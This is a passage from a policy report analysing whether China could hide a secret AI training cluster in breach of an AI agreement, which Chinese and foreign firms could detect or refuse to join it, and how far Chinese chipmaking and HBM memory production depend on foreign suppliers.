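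Under the example agreement, China would have to declare Horinger, which is eight times the minimum size for declaration. The site is also too conspicuous to hide. Villages were demolished to make room for it, and Epoch AI learned from a local government notice when one of the buildings was finished.

The number of chips inside is much less certain. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That range spans ten times the size of a 10,000-unit cluster, so a government could declare the site, understate the number of chips and still be well within the range consistent with satellite evidence.

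An insider would have to reveal the deception, and few people would be in a position to do so. Huawei designed the chips, owns them and runs the data center. SMIC would know roughly how many chips it had made but not where Huawei put them. The missing chips wouldn't stand out in the sales figures either. Cottier and Bye rate one Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 13,000 of them. That is less than 2% of the roughly 907,000 Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

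### What the power companies would see

A cluster of Chinese chips is harder to hide because it uses more electricity. Horinger's equipment needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten estimate for a cluster of that size.

The state controls every power company that might notice a breach of an AI agreement. The central government owns State Grid, which carries power across most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid, which serves Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. It also owns the five largest generating companies. Under the reasoning in the CGN case, the energy companies that SASAC holds for the central government count as a single company.

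Western Inner Mongolia, including Horinger, is an exception because the regional government owns the grid company there, Inner Mongolia Power. The CGN decision did not cover provincial owners, so there is a slightly stronger case for treating this company as a separate actor. But the Party leadership in Beijing chooses the regional officials who control the company, so it could not refuse an order from the national leadership.

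A grid company would see an application for a large connection and then steady demand that hardly fell at night. It could measure the power precisely but not tell what it was for, since many factories also run around the clock. A power shortage would not reveal the cluster either. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a power buildout so large that it could help China narrow the gap in AI.

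A government could also bypass the grid company by putting the cluster next to a power plant. Only the generating company would then know how much power the cluster used. At Qingyang, the state company China Energy Engineering both builds power plants and runs a data center, so one organization could provide both the building and the electricity.

Paperwork may be a better clue to a secret cluster than its electricity load. New data centers in the national hubs must get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI boom is rewiring its power grid*. Many local governments also subsidize data centers' electricity, cutting energy bills by up to half, according to a Financial Times report cited by the consultancy Trivium China (2025). An operator that follows the green-power rule or claims the subsidy leaves records in several offices. The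 operator of a secret cluster would have to falsify those records or plausibly explain why there were none, and inspectors with access to the files could look for false or missing records.

### Private labs and state institutes

The best-known Chinese models come from private developers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes the Kimi models, has private investors including Alibaba, which also has a large AI lab of its own.

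The state also funds research institutes that follow its priorities. They include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which says it is working toward general AI. An institute like these would be the obvious place to start a forbidden training run, because the government would not have to persuade any outside owner. It might still need to borrow engineers from the private labs, since few people have trained a frontier model.

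Beijing has several ways to pressure a private lab, and the most routine is its power to approve products. An AI service that could influence public opinion needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before the public can use it. Strider and SCSP found that the regulator and its local offices had approved 505 generative AI services by March 2025. A secret training run would not need this approval, but the lab's ordinary products would, so the regulator could delay the next release of a lab that refused to help.

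Officials also have influence through money and computing power. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offers companies 500,000 yuan (about $68,000) for each model the regulator approves, and spends 50 million yuan a year helping smaller firms buy computing power. These sums are small for a leading lab, and access to chips matters more. State-backed data centers must use Chinese chips, according to the consultancy Sinolytics, and the central authorities have shown they can influence which customers SMIC serves first.

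China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to help with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law could cover a cluster run by a security agency, in which case an employee who reported the cluster would be committing an offense.

Hawes concludes that Huawei's management has effectively co-opted the company's Communist Party branch, although outsiders often point to such branches inside private companies as another means of control. The Party can reach founders more directly, as it did in February 2025, when Xi held a rare meeting with private technology leaders, including Ren and Liang.

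Information does leak from private labs. A leaked transcript of Liang's remarks gave specifics about Huawei's AI systems and DeepSeek's computing infrastructure, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The company did not choose to disclose this information. Presumably an individual leaked it, which could also happen at a state institute.

### Could a private company refuse Beijing?

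This question is easy to answer for the state companies, because the government can replace their managers. Whether Huawei, Alibaba and the private labs count as state-controlled depends entirely on the answer, because their ownership and appointments are largely independent of the government.

The government has shown several times that it can overpower a large private company. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. The next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. Regulators also took over the insurer Anbang in 2018, and a court sentenced its chairman to 18 years in prison for fraud. None of these companies was resisting a secret order, so the evidence is indirect, but a founder thinking of refusing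 one would remember these cases.

The companies may still be able to resist Beijing, which badly wants them to succeed and cannot easily replace the people who run them. A lab could say it was short of chips, or assign its weaker engineers and let the schedule slip. SMIC bargained over its capacity with some success, despite having far less freedom than DeepSeek has. Stalling might delay a breach of an AI agreement, but it wouldn't expose the breach.

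Every organization in the table scores zero for refusing, because the government could take control of any of them. To pass, an organization needs at least 5 out of 8 and more than zero for refusing. The knowledge column is not part of the total, and is scored as if the organization had done its usual job for the hidden cluster, such as making or hosting the chips.

| Link | Organization | Owners | Managers | Refusing | Harm if found | Total | Knowledge |
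|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, data centers | Huawei | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Processors | SMIC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Memory | CXMT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tools, processors, memory | SiCarrier, PXW, SwaySure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Data centers | State telecom companies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Data centers, labs | Alibaba | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Labs | DeepSeek, Moonshot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
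| Labs | State-backed institutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Electricity | State Grid and other central power companies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Electricity | Inner Mongolia Power | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No organization in the table counts as independent, but the private companies come close. An analyst who thinks they could stall or bargain would give them 1 point for refusing. Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot would then have 6 points, enough to count as independent. SMIC and CXMT would have 4, which is still too few. Even then, the private companies would be unlikely informants, because their staff and most of their property are in China, where no foreign authority could protect them.

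The result changes if a regional government is hiding the cluster from Beijing. Inner Mongolia, for example, could keep its own grid company quiet but not Huawei or another chip supplier, which could safely tell the central government about it.

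## The foreign tools, parts and materials behind Chinese chips

Beijing could overrule every Chinese company in the AI supply chain, so the most likely independent parties are the foreign companies that supply China's chipmakers. How much they matter depends on which of their products SMIC still needs and how long it could keep making chips without them.

### How SMIC makes an Ascend processor

Huawei's engineers first lay out the circuits with design software. The leading programs come from Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany. Since 2019, American companies have needed a license to supply Huawei. The Chinese company Empyrean sells an alternative.

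SMIC then builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate called a mask, and the light changes the photoresist where it lands. A chemical bath removes the changed photoresist, and an etching machine cuts away the uncovered film. Measuring instruments check the width of the lines and whether the new layer is aligned with the one below.

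SMIC does not publish a list of the machines on its Ascend line, but few companies make such machines. ASML makes nearly all the lithography machines of the type SMIC needs, and Nikon of Japan makes the rest. Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in deposition and etching, and KLA of the United States leads in measurement. The photoresist comes mostly from Japanese companies such as JSR.

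The most advanced machines SMIC can use are immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. One exposure is enough for a 28-nanometer chip, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). An Ascend needs a 7-nanometer process, which is several generations more advanced. (These numbers are names for generations of technology, not measurements.)

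To make the finer pattern, SMIC splits it between two or more masks, then exposes and etches the wafer once for each. Engineers call this multipatterning. If a machine can print lines no closer than 80 nanometers apart, printing a second set halfway between them brings the spacing down to 40. Every extra round takes machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip. EUV machines can print many of the same patterns in one exposure.

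The difficulty shows in the design of the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make most of these chips on N+3, its latest process. Each Ascend 950 contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, of about 400 square millimeters each, compared with about 665 for each of the two in the older 910C. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is e<sup>−DA</sup>, where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the die in square centimeters. If *D* were 0.3, a number made up for illustration, about 14% of the larger dies would work and 30% of the smaller ones.

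TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 and concluded that yields would be too low for AI chips, which are much larger. But low yields mainly raise the cost of each chip, and a government building a secret cluster could accept costs that a business could not.

A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found dies made by TSMC, and Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large numbers of TSMC's wafers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI assumes that this stockpile will run out in 2026, which would leave Huawei dependent on SMIC.

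### The Chinese share of each type of tool

Chinese companies supplied about 35% of the equipment used by China's chip industry in 2025, up ten percentage points in a year, according to China Semiconductor Industry Association figures reported in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026). The share was over 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for measurement and 18% for lithography. It was zero for EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

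Both articles describe the 35% as a share of the tools in use, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* calls it a share of purchases. Purchases seem more plausible, because even if half of the year's new tools were Chinese, the share in use could rise from 25% to 35% only if 40% of all the tools in Chinese fabs were new that year. If the 35% refers to purchases, the Chinese share of the tools in use is lower than 35%.

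The averages also combine fabs that make simple chips for cars with the few lines that can make an Ascend. Most of the 18% in lithography is machines for older chips or for packaging. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an executive described a customer that had spent a year without getting its machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, to work properly. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, supplies over 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometer lines, but Nikkei Asia found in 2025 that SMIC's 7-nanometer lines still relied on foreign tools acquired before the export controls.

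In etching, by contrast, the average may understate what China could do. TSMC has begun testing an etching machine from the Chinese company AMEC for its 5-nanometer process. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level advanced chips require, though China might struggle to make enough of them quickly. SMIC could probably replace its foreign etching machines with some loss of output, but it has no proven replacement for its ASML machines.

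### Why installed machines are a weaker dependence

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. If ASML stopped selling to China tomorrow, SMIC would have trouble expanding, but those machines would still work. A supplier can withhold only upkeep for machines it has already sold, so SMIC could go on making chips for as long as it could find parts, chemicals and people to maintain them.

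A single hidden cluster would need very little of this equipment. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100, so a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 20,000 chips, or 40,000 dies. About 143 of these dies fit on a standard wafer. If 30% of the dies work, SMIC would need about 930 wafers.

Suppose each wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and a machine does 100 exposures an hour, well below the 330 wafers an hour that ASML's current flagship can process. One machine could then do all the exposures in less than three weeks. If only 10% of the dies work, the job would take about two months.

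Controls on new machines can therefore slow the growth of China's total computing power considerably while doing little to prevent one hidden cluster. Controls on memory may do more to prevent one, because HBM is scarcer in China than processors.

### Parts, servicing and chemicals

Lithography machines need constant attention. ChinaTalk describes ASML and Tokyo Electron staff who work full time at Chinese fabs, calibrating tools, replacing parts and doing preventive maintenance. The Netherlands and Japan still allow this even at fabs that make advanced chips. The United States forbids its own toolmakers from doing the same.

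Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all these tools would stop working within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop. Most of the service engineers are Chinese, hired locally, and could work for the fabs directly. Some fabs already use outside engineers and gray-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, according to Tom's Hardware.

American toolmakers have been barred from supporting their tools in China's advanced fabs since October 2022, and that ban is the best available test of the one-year estimate. SMIC has kept making 7-nanometer chips and has since introduced N+3, so losing the manufacturer's support did not stop its American tools within a year. This is weaker evidence about lithography, because Chinese tools could do some of the work of a failing American etching machine but not that of a failing ASML scanner.

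One part of a DUV machine that wears out is its light source, a special laser usually supplied by Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to provide a substitute. According to ChinaTalk, nobody really knows what would happen if parts were cut off. A government that cared only about one hidden cluster could strip most of its machines for parts to keep a few running.

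Photoresist looks like a tighter limit, because Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Photoresist also spoils, usually within about a year, so a chipmaker cannot stockpile a decade's supply. But a breach would need only about 140 liters, less than an oil drum holds, assuming 930 wafers with 50 coats each and roughly 3 milliliters per coat.

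The table gives rough estimates of how long SMIC could keep making advanced chips if all foreign supplies of one input stopped. The one-year figure for servicing is the experts' estimate. The others are judgments based on how quickly each input wears out, spoils or becomes outdated.

| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese share | How long production might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | 18% overall in 2025, close to zero on advanced lines | Many years with parts and upkeep, but with little growth |
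| Measurement | KLA | 25% in 2025 | Probably years, with more faulty chips as tools age |
| Etching and deposition | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Over 40% in 2025 | Indefinitely, after a difficult switch to Chinese tools |
| Parts and servicing | ASML, Cymer, Gigaphoton, Tokyo Electron | Unclear | One year at worst, more likely several years with falling output |
| Photoresist | JSR and other Japanese companies | Under 1% in 2026 | Months to about a year |
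| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Unclear | Indefinitely for existing designs, less certain for new ones |

These estimates are for SMIC's normal output. A breach that needs 930 wafers could be over before any of the shortages mattered.

### China's own lithography machines

In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines. Reuters then identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company has only two shareholders, both state-owned, and has taken in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with SiCarrier.

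Aishengna's "mass production" is small by ASML's standards. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year. SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong, were due to receive the first machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that all five of the 2026 machines had arrived for testing, though Reuters expected deliveries later in the year. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that work reliably over thousands of wafers. The Financial Times had compared Yuliangsheng's earlier prototype to a model that ASML introduced in 2008.

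Some of the critical parts still come from Japan, according to TrendForce, so for now a switch from ASML to Aishengna would replace an independent Dutch company with a Chinese state company but leave a few Japanese suppliers in the chain. If Chinese companies learned to make those parts too, this part of the processor link would have no independent party left.

The AI Futures Project expects Chinese DUV machines capable of 7-nanometer production to enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. It used two methods, both based on ASML's history:

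- The world industry took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine, in 1988, to TSMC's 7-nanometer production in 2018. SMEE started in 2002, which gives 2032. Counting instead from the first DUV machines that ASML and SMEE sold gives 2038.
- Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's machines from 2007. ASML needed another eight years to ship a machine capable of 7-nanometer production, and TSMC needed 11 to begin that production, which gives 2033 to 2036.

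The forecast is based on only one company's experience. China can copy what ASML had to invent, hire ASML's former engineers, steal designs and use AI systems that ASML never had. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. But a single weak supplier of lenses or photoresist could delay the whole effort.

A covert breach, though, wouldn't require machines that are ready for large-scale commercial use. Five machines that each managed only ten exposures an hour could process the 930 wafers in about six weeks of continuous running. They would have to align repeated exposures accurately enough for a 7-nanometer chip, which no one has publicly shown they can do. If they can, China could have enough domestic lithography for a hidden cluster well before it has enough to supply its chip industry.

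EUV is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine was completed early that year and fills nearly a whole factory floor, according to OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*. It produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The AI Futures Project's two methods put large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2044.

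The prototype also contains parts from older ASML machines, and parts bought secondhand through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Foreign companies therefore contributed to the prototype, but they may not have known it.

### Trade through Southeast Asia and the MATCH Act

Direct shipments of chipmaking tools from the United States to China fell by 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, but Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together took in $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. Much of the difference comes from their factories in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese customs recorded $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore, up more than 17%, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than twice as much as in 2024.

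This may be legal trade rather than smuggling. Lam's biggest factory is in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA have expanded in Singapore. US rules restrict sales to advanced fabs but allow many sales to fabs that make older chips. Still, US trade figures alone badly understate China's dependence.

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to make the Netherlands and Japan match American controls. ASML can still sell China one immersion model capable of 7-nanometer production, although Dutch rules limit which fabs may buy it. Lawmakers have since weakened the bill, but a later version still restricted sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China, as Reuters reported in *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

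The bill is not yet law. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval it needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Allies would get 150 days to align their rules before the United States imposed its own on their companies. The original bill would have banned servicing of restricted tools, but the compromise would let companies such as ASML continue servicing them with US permission. The bill's effect on machines already in China would depend on how often the United States granted that permission.

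The Dutch government objects to another country regulating its exports. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

### Do export controls prolong China's dependence or end it?

Supporters of the controls can point to lithography. Without EUV machines, Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process this decade. SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of three other Chinese companies called China's toolmaking industry "small,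 fragmented, and weak".

Critics of the controls point to the growing use of Chinese tools. Their share of purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Nikkei Asia calculated that the combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers grew by 473% between 2019 and 2024. Chipmakers used to avoid Chinese tools because foreign ones worked better. Now SMIC and CXMT accept more faulty chips to use Chinese tools, and chipmakers share the settings from their foreign machines to help Chinese toolmakers improve.

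That cooperation could matter most in lithography. ASML perfected its EUV machines by working so closely with TSMC that a TSMC director called them "one team". Chinese lithography companies have lacked a partner like that, because any fab that could buy from ASML did so. Stricter controls would give SMIC a much stronger reason to work that closely with them.

The controls probably sped up China's independence in etching and deposition, while they have kept its lithography years behind. The sharp rise in Chinese tools' share came after the controls of October 2022, and the chipmakers say they had no choice. But the critics' figures don't prove that the controls caused all of this growth. Beijing was already trying to build its own lithography machines in 2002, and it made EUV a national goal in 2015. Since late 2025 it has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity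 from Chinese companies, which it might have done without the controls.

This choice also matters to governments that want an AI agreement. A company that still sells photoresist or laser parts to SMIC can threaten to stop, and it has regular dealings with the fab. Once its government bans all sales, the company loses that leverage and contact, and SMIC has a strong reason to find a Chinese supplier that answers to Beijing.

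## Memory chips, and how much of China's computing power is made at home

SMIC could process the wafers for a hidden cluster in a few weeks, but every processor also needs memory. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the tightest limit on Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026. SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If China can manage without these three foreign companies, no independent party is left in the memory part of the supply chain.

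### Why AI chips need HBM

An AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. They are too large to fit inside the processor, so they sit in memory and the processor fetches them as it works. To produce each new word of an answer, a chip may have to read nearly all the weights it holds. If the memory is slow, the processor spends most of its time waiting.

HBM shortens the wait because thousands of tiny wires connect each stack to the processor beside it. Ordinary memory sits farther from the processor and has many fewer connections to it.

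Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor but different memory. The 950DT's HBM delivers 4 terabytes a second, while the 950PR's memory, probably similar to the LPDDR used in phones, delivers 1.6. Reading 96 gigabytes of weights takes the 950DT about 24 milliseconds and the 950PR about 60. A chip answering one user at a time has to read the weights for each word, so memory speed limits the 950DT to roughly 42 words a second and the 950PR to 17, however fast the processor is.

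Slow memory slows a chip less when the chip can use each weight for many calculations before fetching the next. That happens when a model reads a long prompt, the job Huawei designed the 950PR for, and when developers train a model on existing text. But reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems, requires the model to write a lot of text, so a cluster of 950PRs would do that part of a forbidden training run slowly.

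HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 90% chance of surviving the process, 43% of eight-layer stacks (0.9^8) would work, but only 28% of twelve-layer stacks. Epoch AI thinks CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is more likely to be producing eight-layer stacks, so it assumes the 950DTs made in 2026 are a version with 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144.

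### Where Huawei gets memory for 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table divides them by the source of their memory. Multiplying the number of chips in each row by the chip's computing power gives a total of 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 880,000 that Epoch AI calculated.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
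|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All sources | | 1,500,000 | | 870,000 |

Without a foreign memory supplier, Huawei could build the 750,000 chips that use slower memory and the 240,000 that use Chinese HBM. These 990,000 chips are 66% of the total and provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 57% of the computing power.

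The H100-equivalent measures only how fast a chip can calculate, so it doesn't reflect slower memory. Three-quarters of these 990,000 chips would be 950PRs. Together, the 990,000 chips could read about 2.2 million terabytes a second from memory, compared with about 4 million if they all had the 950DT's HBM.

The 990,000 figure depends heavily on where the 950PR's memory comes from, which Huawei has not disclosed. Epoch AI infers that CXMT could supply it, because by early 2026 CXMT was making enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of these chips. A purported photo of a 950PR also shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT certainly has the ability, as 虎嗅网's *长鑫科技G5宣布量产，看点何在？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes it as the first company in the world to mass-produce LPDDR6, the newest generation. But if the 950PR's memory is foreign, Huawei could build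 only 240,000 chips without foreign memory, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s.

### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 10.4 million stacks. The chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 contained about 6.1 million. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei loses a fifth of its chips when it joins the memory to the processors, so it would have used up 7.6 million stacks and had 2.8 million left. Each 910C contains eight stacks, or ten after allowing for the same losses, so the remaining stacks would have been enough for 280,000 chips.

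Smuggling accounts for the other 150,000 chips in that row of the table. Huawei could use smuggled HBM for part of its 2025 production and save the same amount of its stockpile for 2026.

Nobody has good data on how much HBM smugglers bring into China. Epoch AI assumed that a sharp rise in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory came from smuggled HBM, and converted the increase into gigabytes at $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. If there had been no smuggling, Huawei would make about 1.27 million chips in 2026 instead of 1.5 million, and the share without foreign memory would rise from 66% to 78%.

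The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. That figure supports the total but doesn't show where the memory came from.

### What happens when the stockpile runs out

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers, CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company that Epoch AI assumes makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

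The forecast starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT sets aside for HBM. These rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so most of the growth in late 2026 will add to chip output in 2027. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% over the period as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

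On these assumptions, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM grows from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to roughly 1 million in 2028. Huawei would therefore need until about 2028 to make as much with Chinese HBM alone as it made in 2026 with memory from all sources.

These numbers could be too high because the model assumes that HBM is always the tightest limit. If SMIC cannot make enough processors, or too many chips fail in packaging, Huawei will make fewer chips than forecast. The numbers could also be too low because they leave out chips with slower memory. Huawei's published plans include no new chips of this kind through 2029, but it could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce.

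One million H100-equivalents would be only about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028, but it would fill a hundred clusters of 10,000.

Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which would require China's memory makers to process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That looks hard to achieve. The Japanese bank Nomura estimates that CXMT will be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and aims for about 600,000 in 2030, according to a Taiwanese news report, *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026). If CXMT meets that target, other Chinese companies would still have to process more than twice as many wafers as CXMT to reach 2 million.

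### Has CXMT begun mass production?

*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25, 2026 that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Ten days later, Chinese headlines said that CXMT was mass-producing HBM3E, the type that accounts for most HBM revenue worldwide.

The headlines come from a research note by the bank Morgan Stanley, not from an announcement by CXMT. According to 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), the bank wrote that CXMT started mass production in November and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was 40%.

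Earlier reports make a November start plausible. In September, 虎嗅网 described CXMT's HBM3E as still in trial production. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* then reported that CXMT had begun making it in small quantities. On October 28, Reuters cited a person familiar with the plans who expected limited production to begin within two months.

So Downing and Morgan Stanley probably do not contradict each other. Chip companies often say "mass production" has begun when they start making a product for customers, even if they make very little at first. CXMT could have reached that point in November without producing HBM in volume.

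The yield is more doubtful. Two days before Morgan Stanley's note, Nomura estimated that only about 25% of CXMT's HBM passed final testing, according to 林. Sources told Reuters in October that the yield was 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. The banks may be counting at different stages, since chips that pass an early test can still fail the last one. A 40% yield would give CXMT 60% more HBM from the same wafers than a 25% yield.

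CXMT's product is also slower than its name suggests. One of the Reuters sources said that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. The completion of CXMT's new Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM predates these reports and now looks too high for 2026, unless Huawei has another Chinese source. If CXMT began processing wafers for mass production in November, memory from the first wafers would be in finished AI chips around April 2027.

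Huawei may have such a source. Downing reported that it is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. 快科技 thinks this is a custom design, separate from the standard HBM3E that CXMT sells to other customers. The memory could come from a Chinese company or from Huawei's existing stock of foreign chips. If the 240,000 chips are left out entirely, Huawei's 2026 output without foreign memory falls to 750,000 chips, or 380,000 H100-equivalents, all with slower memory. The best estimate is therefore 380,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, if the 950PR's memory is Chinese.

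The late start undermines the forecast less for later years. Morgan Stanley expects China to make enough HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 AI chips. If Huawei got 70% of that supply, as Epoch AI assumes for that year, it could build 560,000 chips. At half an H100 each, they would equal about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which is consistent with growth from 120,000 in 2026 to 1 million in 2028. Even so, Morgan Stanley estimates that more than 80% of the AI chips China ships in 2027 will have to be made without Chinese HBM.

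The shortage is already raising prices. HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%. A government that wanted one secret cluster could get around the shortage by giving that cluster first claim on CXMT's output and letting commercial buyers wait.

Chinese HBM also depends on foreign tools, as SMIC's processors do. To build a stack, a memory maker etches tiny vertical holes through each die to carry signals, grinds the wafers until they are very thin, and bonds the layers together. Epoch AI lists the leading toolmakers for this work as Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for etching, DISCO of Japan for grinding, and EV Group of Austria and SUSS MicroTec of Germany for holding the thin wafers in place. US export controls cover few of the grinding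 and bonding tools, so CXMT has been able to buy them openly.

### The AI chips already in China

A government that wanted to hide a cluster soon would care more about the AI chips it already has, many of which are smuggled Nvidia processors, than about what Huawei can make in 2028.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Legal imports and Chinese production had supplied roughly another 1.2 million. The estimate puts the smuggled share at about a third of the country's total, though it could be anywhere from about 19% to 57%.

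The researchers estimated the amount in two ways. They first added up known cases in which chips went missing or were allegedly diverted to China, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

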